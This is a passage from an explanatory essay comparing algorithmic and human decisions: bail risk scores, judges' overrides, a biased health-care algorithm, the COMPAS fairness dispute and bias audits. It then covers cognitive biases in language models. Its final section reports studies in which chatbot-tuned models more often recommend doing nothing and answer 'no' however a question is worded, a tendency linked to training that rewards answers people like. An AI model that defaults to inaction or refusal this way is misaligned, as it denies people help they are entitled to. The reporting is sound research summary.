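Noise may explain part of the algorithm's advantage in New York, but Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, emphasises what he calls "current offense bias". Judges treated high-risk defendants as low-risk when the current charge was minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it was serious. Sunstein notes that the bail study covers this bias in only two sentences. He compares it to availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The current charge is the most vivid fact at the hearing, but a long list of old convictions is a better predictor of future behaviour.

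Judges may have good reasons to treat serious charges differently, since the consequences are worse if a person accused of attempted murder disappears than if an accused shoplifter does. That might justify detaining someone accused of attempted murder whose risk of flight is fairly low, but it is a weaker defence of releasing an accused shoplifter who will very probably not come back. In New York, the law told judges to consider only the risk of flight, so giving extra weight to the seriousness of the charge went beyond their task, whether or not it was a cognitive bias.

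Sunstein concludes that well-designed algorithms should be able to avoid many cognitive biases. But Oxford Law Blogs' *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, a shorter version of the argument, includes the caveat that algorithms "could be built so as to display them." Developers could easily do this by training an algorithm on judges' past decisions instead of on what defendants did after release. Such an algorithm would be less noisy than the judges but no less biased, because it would learn to give the current charge too much weight, just as Goldberg's formulas kept any mistaken weights the clinicians had used.

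So algorithms are not automatically free of cognitive biases. The New York algorithm avoided this bias because its designers chose to predict an actual event instead of a judge's opinion. That choice gives less protection when the record of events is unfair, as arrest records can be.

The bail study's figures on race also show that avoiding a cognitive bias is different from reducing a group disparity. According to Oxford Law Blogs, an algorithm that kept crime at its current level would detain 40.8 per cent fewer Black defendants and 44.6 per cent fewer Hispanic defendants. But it would detain 41.9 per cent fewer people overall, so Black defendants would make up a slightly larger share of those in jail than under the judges.

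### When judges override the score

In most courts that use risk scores, the judge can ignore them. Meehl explained in 1954 why this might be sensible. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should then override the formula. But experts may see such exceptions too often.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express this with two functions:

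model's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X is the recorded information, such as age and previous convictions. U is useful information that the model lacks, such as the broken leg. The last term, ε, is the effect of irrelevant or nearly irrelevant influences, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner. Letting judges override the model improves predictions if they gain more accuracy from U than they lose through ε and through giving the facts in X the wrong weights.

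Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city did better or worse than an algorithm. The judges see the algorithm's risk score and often depart from it. Strict judges have fewer released defendants who misbehave simply because they release fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at that judge's own release rate. They estimated how detained defendants would have behaved by using differences between judges who received similar cases and extrapolating from the more lenient ones.

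Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but they did not have more experience or different politics, and they used the recorded facts in the same way. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The researchers also built an algorithm that copied judges' decisions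 from the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed it, which suggests that they were noticing real broken legs. The worse judges did less well than the copy, much like Goldberg's clinicians.

The worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant before them. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people. These extra detentions did not detectably improve their results. This is stronger evidence that irrelevant factors influence working judges than the parole study provides, although the researchers describe their explanations of why judges differ as suggestive.

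A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave the opposite result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 bail hearings. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw the defendant's Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation. The assessment is a widely used points system based on age and roughly eight facts about criminal history. The judge chose between cash bail, which defendants must pay before release, and release on a signed promise to return.

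Because the groups were selected at random, the share of people who would behave well if released without cash bail should be about the same in both. So if the judge releases fewer of these people without cash bail in one group, the judge must be wrongly demanding cash from more of them. This lets the researchers calculate the difference in error rates without knowing what each person would have done.

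Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from 69.9 to 75.5 per cent of cases, but did not reduce the judge's errors. Following the recommendation automatically would have produced more errors about both missed court dates and new violent crime than letting the judge decide without it. Many of these errors would have been unnecessary demands for cash.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. In the hearings without a recommendation, the points system would have recommended cash bail in 36.5 per cent of cases, and the judge required it in 25.2 per cent. When most people would behave well, a stricter policy tends to make more mistakes, even if it ranks defendants by risk better than a judge does. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in strictness by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. The Wisconsin trial tested the recommendation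 as the court received it, including the cut-off somebody had chosen. It also tested only one points system in one county, so it provides little evidence about the more complex algorithm in the New York study.

Recommendations have had larger effects elsewhere. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright thinks it may have changed the consequences for the judge as well as providing information. Judges who release someone against a recommendation take the blame if that person commits a crime, but they can point to the recommendation if they followed it. If so, an algorithm could make judges more lenient even if it gave them no new information about the defendant.

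Judges can also override recommendations more often for some groups than for others. The New York news site Hell Gate describes a Data Collaborative for Justice study of violent felony cases in which the city's assessment tool recommended release. Judges set bail for Black defendants at a rate 51 per cent higher than for white defendants. Some of the gap could reflect facts the tool doesn't record, but the study suggests that a consistent score won't make decisions consistent when judges choose which defendants to apply it to.

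Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the evidence up to 2025 and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Researchers know little about when it helps for judges to override the scores. A court could try to learn which of its judges override well and give the others less freedom to do so, but this would be hard to justify to a defendant who would have fared better with a different judge.

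### From predicting better to deciding better

Better predictions do not always produce better decisions, even if a court cares only about risk. In the earlier example, the defendant's true risk is 30 per cent, three judges rate it at 20, 50 and 35, and the model rates it at 40. If the court detains everybody whose risk is above 38 per cent, this defendant should go free, and two of the three judges would release them. The model has a lower mean squared error than the judges, but it would wrongly detain every such defendant because it gives them all the same rating.

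Like the bank's minimum score, the cut-off of 38 per cent is a choice, not a prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this choice as normative, meaning that no amount of data can settle it. The tools are also not very good at distinguishing people who will misbehave from those who will not. Researchers often measure this by pairing people who later misbehaved with people who did not, and counting how often the tool gave the person who misbehaved the higher score. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. A review of six American pretrial tools found figures between 64 and 73 per cent.

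Courts also have aims besides reducing risk, most clearly in sentencing. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The improvement in public safety the designers expected did not appear.

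If the only aim is to prevent crime, leniency towards young defendants looks like an error, because young people reoffend more often. But many people think that the young are less to blame for what they do and are more likely to change, which makes youth a reason for a lighter sentence even though it raises the predicted risk. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), strictly following Virginia's risk scores would have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to those of others. A more accurate formula would not have removed this conflict, and might have made it worse by measuring the effect of youth more precisely.

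*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) adds that accuracy may not be a court's most important goal, since people may see a human decision about an individual as more legitimate than a rule. It also gives practical reasons to allow overrides, such as errors in the data and unusual cases.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", the New York bail study, calls this type of problem "omitted-payoff bias", meaning that an algorithm can seem better than a judge because the comparison omits something the judge was trying to achieve. The study checked several other outcomes, including violent crime and the racial make-up of the jail population, and found that the algorithm could improve on the judges without making these worse. It could not check outcomes that nobody had recorded, such as whether a defendant would lose a job or who would look after their children.

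But judges cannot use unstated aims to excuse every bad prediction. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges may legally consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and they may not detain someone for refusing to admit guilt. When the law limits a decision this narrowly, making good decisions is mostly a matter of predicting well, and a judge whose overrides are no better than random is doing the job badly. Sentencing judges have a wider task, so the same record of failed predictions would be weaker evidence that their sentences were wrong.

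## How does unfairness enter a model, and is it easier to find there than in a person?

The designers of the New York bail algorithm trained it to predict missed court dates instead of judges' decisions, so it did not copy judges' mistakes. People choose the outcome, inputs and past cases for every model, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination gets in through these choices. Fitting the formula afterwards leaves little room for further unfairness. A dishonest developer could still add a hidden penalty for women, but anyone with the same data could train a second model and find that it predicted better.

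### A target that stands in badly for what matters

Health systems in the United States give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial algorithms to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these, using a hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients for extra help if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

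The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty, lack of transport or distrust of doctors can keep a sick person from getting treatment. An accurate prediction of costs therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

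This algorithm was consistent, because two patients with identical insurance records would get identical scores. Its fault was that it scored patients by the predicted cost of their care, which should have little relevance if the aim is to help the sickest people. The manufacturer chose costs because the programmes exist partly to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes do not reduce costs overall, and work mainly by preventing emergencies.

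To estimate the harm, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model has to predict. When the researchers trained new models that differed only in their target, the improvement was smaller. The Black share of the top group was 14.1 per cent when the model predicted costs and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic illnesses.

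Doctors could have corrected the problem, because they saw more information about many patients and helped decide whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score, it would have been 26.9 per cent.

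### Records that past decisions have shaped

A model can also have a sensible target but learn from misleading records. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people. They found a weapon in 1.7 per cent of frisks.

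Suppose that 1.7 per cent of people in every group had a weapon and that a frisk always found it. In 10,000 stops of each group, officers would find about 75 weapons on white pedestrians and 97 on Black pedestrians. A model trained on weapons found per stop would rate Black pedestrians about 30 per cent riskier, although both groups are equally likely to be armed. The developers could avoid this mistake by training the model only on people whom officers had frisked.

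Bias in arrest records is harder to correct. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a city where Black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate and the police catch every offender, but half of all arrests of Black residents are false. Black residents then have twice as many arrests per head as white residents. If the model predicts something that courts record accurately, such as missed court dates, it can learn that an arrest means less when the person is Black, but only if it has information about race. If the model predicts future arrests, even information about race won't help, because the target contains the same false arrests as the inputs.

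Hiring records have a similar weakness, since a firm learns how well people work only if it hires them. In another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, a manager feels threatened by competent women and, among women, hires only those who interview badly. The firm's records omit the interviews, so they show women who looked good on paper but did worse than men with the same qualifications. A model trained on these records would underrate women who apply later, and a person who studied them would probably make the same mistake.

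A model trained to predict whom managers hired, or how they rated their staff, will copy the managers' prejudices, just as one trained on judges' decisions would copy the judges' mistakes.

### Removing race or sex from the inputs

Some rules excluded groups without mentioning them long before machine learning. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the rule unlawful, even though the company had applied it consistently. American lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intention behind it.

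A model can find proxies like the diploma by itself. If a bank deletes ethnicity from its records but keeps applicants' streets, a model can still use the streets to infer ethnicity where neighbourhoods are segregated. Dropping every proxy isn't an attractive solution either, because proxies often carry legitimate information. Almost everything that predicts repayment, including a steady job, will be more common in some groups than in others.

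Deleting the attribute can even make a model less fair. Suppose a sales company uses managers' ratings to predict who will sell the most, but the managers rate men sensibly and give every woman the lowest rating. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a model with no information about sex has to interpret a low rating the same way for everyone, so it underestimates the women. A model that knows who is a woman can learn from past sales that women's ratings don't predict their sales, and ignore them. Using data on a national sample of American teenagers, they also found that a university could admit substantially more Black students, with the same average grades, if its algorithm took account of race. The law often forbids using such attributes, however, because it was written with prejudiced people in mind.

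### Thin data on some groups

The less data a developer has about a group, the less accurate the predictions for it will be. If a share q of the group repays its loans and the bank has records of n randomly chosen members, the bank's estimate of q will typically be wrong by about

√(q(1 − q) / n)

If half the group repays, an estimate of its repayment rate is typically off by 1 percentage point with 2,500 records and by 10 points with 25. The error could favour the smaller group or harm it, but a model will repeat it for every later applicant from that group until somebody updates the model. A shortage of data may also help explain why facial recognition systems perform worse on women and Black people, a finding that Obermeyer and colleagues cite.

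A firm's records can also cover many people but contain too few facts about each. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an employer that knows which high school each applicant attended but not how well they did there. Black students in the United States attend weaker schools on average, and this employer's model cannot identify the ones who excelled.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Whether a model is unfair can also depend on how people measure unfairness. The best-known argument about this concerns the COMPAS risk scores. In May 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted everyone who scored 5 or more as higher risk. These are the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

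| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Share rated low risk, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest, among people rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be rated higher risk. White defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to be rated lower risk.

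Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied by citing the bottom row. A higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups, since roughly six in ten people who received one in each group were arrested again. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Chouldechova (2017) reports in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that they argued the right test is calibration, meaning that people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. COMPAS roughly passes that test too.

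Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right about the numbers, because an equation connects the four rows of the table:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk.

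The equation follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000, 1,000p people reoffend, and the model correctly rates 1,000p(1 − FNR) of them as high-risk. For each correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing that number by the 1,000(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the FPR.

Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for two groups, one with a base rate of 50 per cent and the other with a base rate of 20 per cent. For the first group,

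FPR = 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

and for the second,

FPR = 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

An innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to be rated high-risk as one in the second, although the rating is equally reliable for both groups. A court could equalise the false positive rates by rating more people in the second group as high-risk. If that group had 1,000 people, a false positive rate of 20 per cent would mean 160 false positives alongside 160 correct ratings, so the PPV would fall to 50 per cent. A judge would then have to remember that "high-risk" meant an 80 per cent chance of reoffending for a defendant in the first group and 50 per cent for one in the second.

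When two groups have different base rates, no model can have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate for both, unless it never wrongly rates anyone as high-risk. In Broward County, the difference in base rates accounts for much of the gap that ProPublica found. If COMPAS had the same PPV and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, the equation would still give a false positive rate of 38 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants.

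The gap can do harm even though it is partly unavoidable. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives people rated high-risk a longer sentence. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the added time multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If a high-risk rating added two years, the Broward County figures would mean that Black defendants who had no new arrest received sentences about five months longer, on average, than white defendants who had no new arrest.

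Which measure matters also depends on who is asking. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, which the PPV measures. The false positive rate is more relevant to a defendant who would never have reoffended and wants to know why people like them keep getting high scores. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and the equation doesn't determine whose question should take priority.

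Both sides also relied on flawed data. "Reoffending" here means a new arrest, so if police arrest innocent Black people more often, the base rates are wrong and COMPAS could be well calibrated to arrests but not to actual reoffending. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had also made a mistake in processing the records, which raised the overall share of people with a new arrest from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting this changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

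The dispute was about race, but COMPAS scores were less consistent between women and men. Among people with the highest scores, 47.5 per cent of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Questioning a model and questioning a person

Kleinberg and colleagues' main reply to critics of algorithms is that discrimination should be easier to prove when a model is involved. Suppose a woman suspects that a firm rejected her because of her sex. The manager may lie about the reason or may not know it. According to a study they cite, recruiters spend an average of six seconds on a CV. In a well-known experiment, CVs with typically African-American names got far fewer replies from employers than similar CVs with common white names. This is strong evidence of discrimination in general, but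 it doesn't show why a manager rejected a particular applicant.

If the firm used a model, an investigator can rerun it with only the applicant's sex changed, and can also test the choices behind the model:

| Possible source of unfairness | What the investigator needs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The target, and records of other outcomes | Train a model on a different target and compare the gaps between groups |
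| Past cases | The training data, and records of everyone who applied | Check whether the people in the training data resemble the applicants |
| Inputs | The list of inputs, and each person's race or sex | Compare decisions about people from different groups who are equally good risks |
| Training | The training data and the model itself | Train a second model and see whether it predicts much better |

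All this requires the firm to have kept its data and the exact version of the model that made the decision, and an outsider with the legal right and the skill to examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues, who want the law to require such records, admit that keeping them could be expensive, especially for web search and online advertising, where new data arrive constantly. But they point out that after the 2008 financial crisis, American law made firms keep records of every transaction in a 400-trillion-dollar market. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

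The investigator also has to choose the right test. A common method is to compare people of different races who are alike in every other recorded respect. A model that doesn't use race will always pass this test, even if it penalises residents of a street where nearly everyone is Black, because the test compares them only with others on the same street. Duke Power would also have passed, since the test would have compared Black employees without diplomas to white employees without diplomas.

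Jung and colleagues propose a better method. They use all the available facts to estimate each person's risk, such as the chance of carrying a weapon, and then compare decisions about people from different groups who have the same estimated risk. In the New York data, the raw gap in frisk rates between white people and Black or Hispanic people was 13 to 14 percentage points. The usual method of adjusting for every fact on the officers' forms shrank the gap to 3 or 4 points, but among people who were equally likely to be armed, it was about 15 points. The usual method hid most of the disparity because it adjusted for reasons like "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which were a poor guide to who had a weapon. Officers may have noticed things they did not write down, but a gap of at least 7.5 points remained even when the researchers allowed for a lot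 of missing information.

So investigators can find discrimination in human decisions too, if the decision-makers keep good records. The police had to fill in a form after every stop, and few managers do this after reading a CV. But the forms show only a pattern across more than a million decisions. Nobody can repeat a single stop with a white pedestrian who behaves exactly as the Black one did, to see whether the officer would act differently.

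Models have a clearer advantage over people in repairing unfairness. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer of the health algorithm, the company repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they developed a new target that combined health with costs, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. An employer that sends its managers on a course about unconscious bias will struggle to find out whether the course changed anything.

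A model also lets us see the trade-off involved in making it fairer. The patients ranked in the top 3 per cent by Obermeyer and colleagues' cost model accounted for 16.5 per cent of all spending, compared with 12.1 per cent for the top 3 per cent ranked by their model of chronic illnesses. A hospital that cares about both health and money can use these figures to choose between the models, although it may be reluctant to defend its choice in public.

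### Secrecy, and mistakes on a large scale

Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both the health study and the paper with Kleinberg. The health study supports the optimistic view in that paper, but it also shows how much finding unfairness depends on access. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, along with patients' medical records, and they describe this access as a rare opportunity. The manufacturer had enough data to confirm the problem, but did so only after outsiders told it where to look.

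Florida's open-records law let ProPublica obtain two years of COMPAS scores, so it could count the errors. Northpointe told ProPublica some of the factors in its formula, such as education and employment, but kept the calculations secret. Journalists could therefore find a disparity, but they could not change a defendant's answers and rerun the score, the test that is supposed to make models easier to examine than people. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this secrecy in Eric Loomis's case. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that public agencies often depend on companies that do not want to reveal how their products work.

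Outsiders may not know that a model exists, in which case they can't ask to test it. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the state found six high-risk systems in use, a year after telling the public it had none.

A further objection is that an unfair model can harm more people than an unfair person can. A prejudiced loan officer can harm only the applicants that officer sees, whereas the industry estimates that health systems apply tools like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied to about 200 million Americans a year. Consistency makes this worse for the people a model gets wrong, because they lose the second chance that noise in human judgment, despite its faults, would give them. Suppose five banks each have a loan officer with a 30 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a certain applicant. If the officers decide independently, the chance that all five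 refuse is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If all five banks instead rely on the same score, and it is wrong about such applicants 30 per cent of the time, the chance that all five refuse is 30 per cent.

This comparison is too favorable to the loan officers, because officers who share a prejudice do not decide independently. Scale also has an advantage, since a mistake that affects millions of people shows up clearly in the data and one correction can reach all of them. But this helps only if somebody checks the data, and until the mistake is corrected, it does far more damage than one officer could.

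### What an audit can miss

People may be less inclined to look for unfairness in a model because a score seems more objective than a manager's opinion, as it did to Bigman and colleagues' participants. A manager who says "we have never had much luck with women in this job" is likely to be challenged, but when a model turns the same experience into a low predicted score, it looks like a fact about the applicant.

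Official audits are supposed to prevent this. New York City requires them for some hiring software, and the EU's AI Act requires assessments of high-risk systems. But *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study showing that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. An average could hide this if, for example, a tool selected 30 of 100 white applicants and 10 of 100 Black applicants for office jobs, but 10 of 100 white and 30 of 100 Black applicants for warehouse jobs. It would select 20 per cent of each group overall, so an auditor who checked only the total would find nothing wrong.

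Ragnedda and Ruiu argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026) that audits often start too late, after an institution has chosen what its system should predict. They want auditors to also ask who set the goals, who gains from the system and who can contest its results. The health algorithm, they write, was "competently predicting the wrong thing". An auditor who checked only whether it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients would have approved it.

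## Are language models free of human biases, and do they state their real reasons?

COMPAS and the two-feature formula each use a fixed list of facts about a person. The total on a pair of dice is not on either list, so it cannot affect the score. This is the best reason to expect such models to be free of cognitive biases, but it does not apply to language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT. A language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, most of it written by people, and developers then train it further to give helpful answers. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* traces models' biases partly to this human material. A bank could also give a language model a whole loan application, including the covering letter and the loan officer's notes, and anything in those pages might affect the answer.

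Even consistency is less certain with a language model. The toy bank's formula takes only two digits as input, so it treats all applicants with a steady job and a missed payment the same. A language model might be given one application that begins with the job and another that begins with the missed payment, which are different inputs even though the cases are alike. If the bank ran the first application 500 times and always got the same answer, it still would not know whether the second would get that answer.

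### The dice again

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) at Bocconi University tested a model called Jev on versions of classic psychology experiments. Jev reads a written case and returns a choice and a probability for each option, rather than a written reply, so that other software can use the output directly. The researchers collected 41,500 responses in the autumn of 2026.

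One test adapted the experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Jev read the statement "Two dice were tossed, and their sum was 3", or another total from 2 to 12, followed by a shoplifting case. It then gave a probability to each sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months, from which the researchers calculated an average sentence. The average was 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 months after a 9, a difference of 0.30 months, or about nine days. The difference for the legal professionals was 2.53 months.

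Jev's answers therefore moved about an eighth as far as the people's did, but the comparison favors Jev. The professionals used the dice to set the prosecutor's demand, and courts normally take such demands seriously. Jev was told only that somebody had tossed two dice, so it had less reason to use the number. The narrow scale also limited how far its answers could move.

Other language models anchor too. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models from four companies 30 short management decisions, five for each of six biases, in 12,350 calls. Each decision came in two versions, one of which added something that should not matter, such as an arbitrary number. The models chose from a numbered list of options, ten times per version, and Kraishan scored the change as

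s = k × (T − C) / (n − 1)

C is the average option chosen without the addition, T is the average with it, and n is the number of options. The factor k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a change in the direction people usually err. Suppose a model chooses option 4 on average from a list of 11, and option 5.6 after reading a high number. Its score is 1.6/10, or 0.16. The average score for anchoring was about the same, and all seven models had positive scores.

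Researchers disagree about whether better models anchor less. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites two studies in which models trained to reason before answering anchored less, and another in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when told to ignore the anchor.

### Famous puzzles and unfamiliar ones

Jev did much better than people on some tests, but not always for reassuring reasons. In one famous puzzle, people read about somebody and judge whether that person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. Many choose the second answer because it suits the description. It cannot be more likely, because everyone who has the job and belongs to the group also has the job:

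P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Jev answered the original puzzle correctly all 500 times. The researchers then wrote an adapted version that relies on the same rule, and Jev got it wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. They wrote 30 more versions and collected 15,000 responses to them, of which 54 per cent were wrong. Jev was always right on eleven of these versions and always wrong on nine. On two of the 30, it was always right with the answers in one order and always wrong with the order reversed.

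Jev would have solved the original puzzle correctly every time and made the same mistake on the adapted one every time, even though both describe the same logical problem. The inconsistency appears only when someone compares its answers to the two versions.

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports a similar pattern in more conventional language models. The models solved 96 per cent of ordinary textbook exercises in probability, but only 59 per cent of exercises designed to mislead intuition, though the best model solved 84 per cent of these. When the researchers disguised well-known paradoxes, accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on average.

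One disguised exercise resembles the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host, who knows what is behind them, opens a losing door. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden sheep". The contestant wants the golden sheep and is the only one who can recognise it. The host opens one of the other two doors, choosing at random if both hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

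To see whether switching is still right, imagine 300 games:

- In 100 games, the contestant first picks the golden sheep. The host has to reveal the ordinary sheep, so all 100 games fit the story.
- In 100 games, the contestant first picks the car. The host reveals either sheep at random, so about 50 games fit.
- In 100 games, the contestant first picks the ordinary sheep. The host has to reveal the golden one, so no games fit.

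The contestant already has the golden sheep in 100 of the 150 games that fit the description, so they should not switch. Several models answered "switch", which is the right answer to the Monty Hall problem but not to this similar-looking question.

Some of the stronger models identified the original puzzle despite the disguise, and newer models may well solve most of these exercises. Jhang cites a study in which GPT-5 broke the rule about jobs and activist groups in 18.8 per cent of its judgements, while people broke it in 58.5 per cent of theirs. So a language model can be much less prone to a fallacy than people are. But a court or bank that wants to check this should write new questions, because a model trained on psychology textbooks may have memorised the answers to the old ones.

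### The same question, asked differently

People often choose a certain outcome when a question describes the results as gains, but take more risks when it describes the same results as losses. In the original experiment, the share of people who chose the certain outcome fell from 72 per cent with the gains wording to 22 per cent with the losses wording. The share of Jev's answers that chose it fell only from 100 per cent to 97 per cent, and Jev never chose the risky option in an adapted version.

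The probabilities behind these choices were far less stable. Describing the results as losses raised the probability Jev gave the risky option by an average of 34 percentage points in the original version, and lowered it by 11 points in the adapted one. This matters because software often acts on the probability. Imperatrice and colleagues imagine a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if its probability is at least 80 per cent and otherwise passes it to a person. A drop from 83 to 77 per cent would send the request to a person even though the model's preferred answer stayed the same. A bank with a minimum score would have the same problem.

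The order of the answers mattered too. In one test, Jev chose between a programme that eliminated one risk completely and a programme that prevented more harm overall. It chose the programme that prevented more harm 99.6 per cent of the time when that programme came second, but only 65.6 per cent when it came first. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive even to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral views were unsound.

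Language models can have stronger biases than people, and some that people lack. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 Americans on moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning that they more often recommended doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, which people did not do. Such a model might answer "no" both when a bank asks whether to approve a loan and when it asks whether to refuse it.

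A further experiment suggests that these two biases come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot, rather than from the human text it first learns from. The researchers compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text did not show the biases, while the version that developers had trained further to be a good chatbot showed both strongly. Maximilian Maier suggests that rewarding answers people like can produce biases nobody intended. All four models are now old, and this experiment covers only one model family, so current chatbots may behave differently. But if the explanation is right, cleaning the training text would not be enough to prevent the biases.

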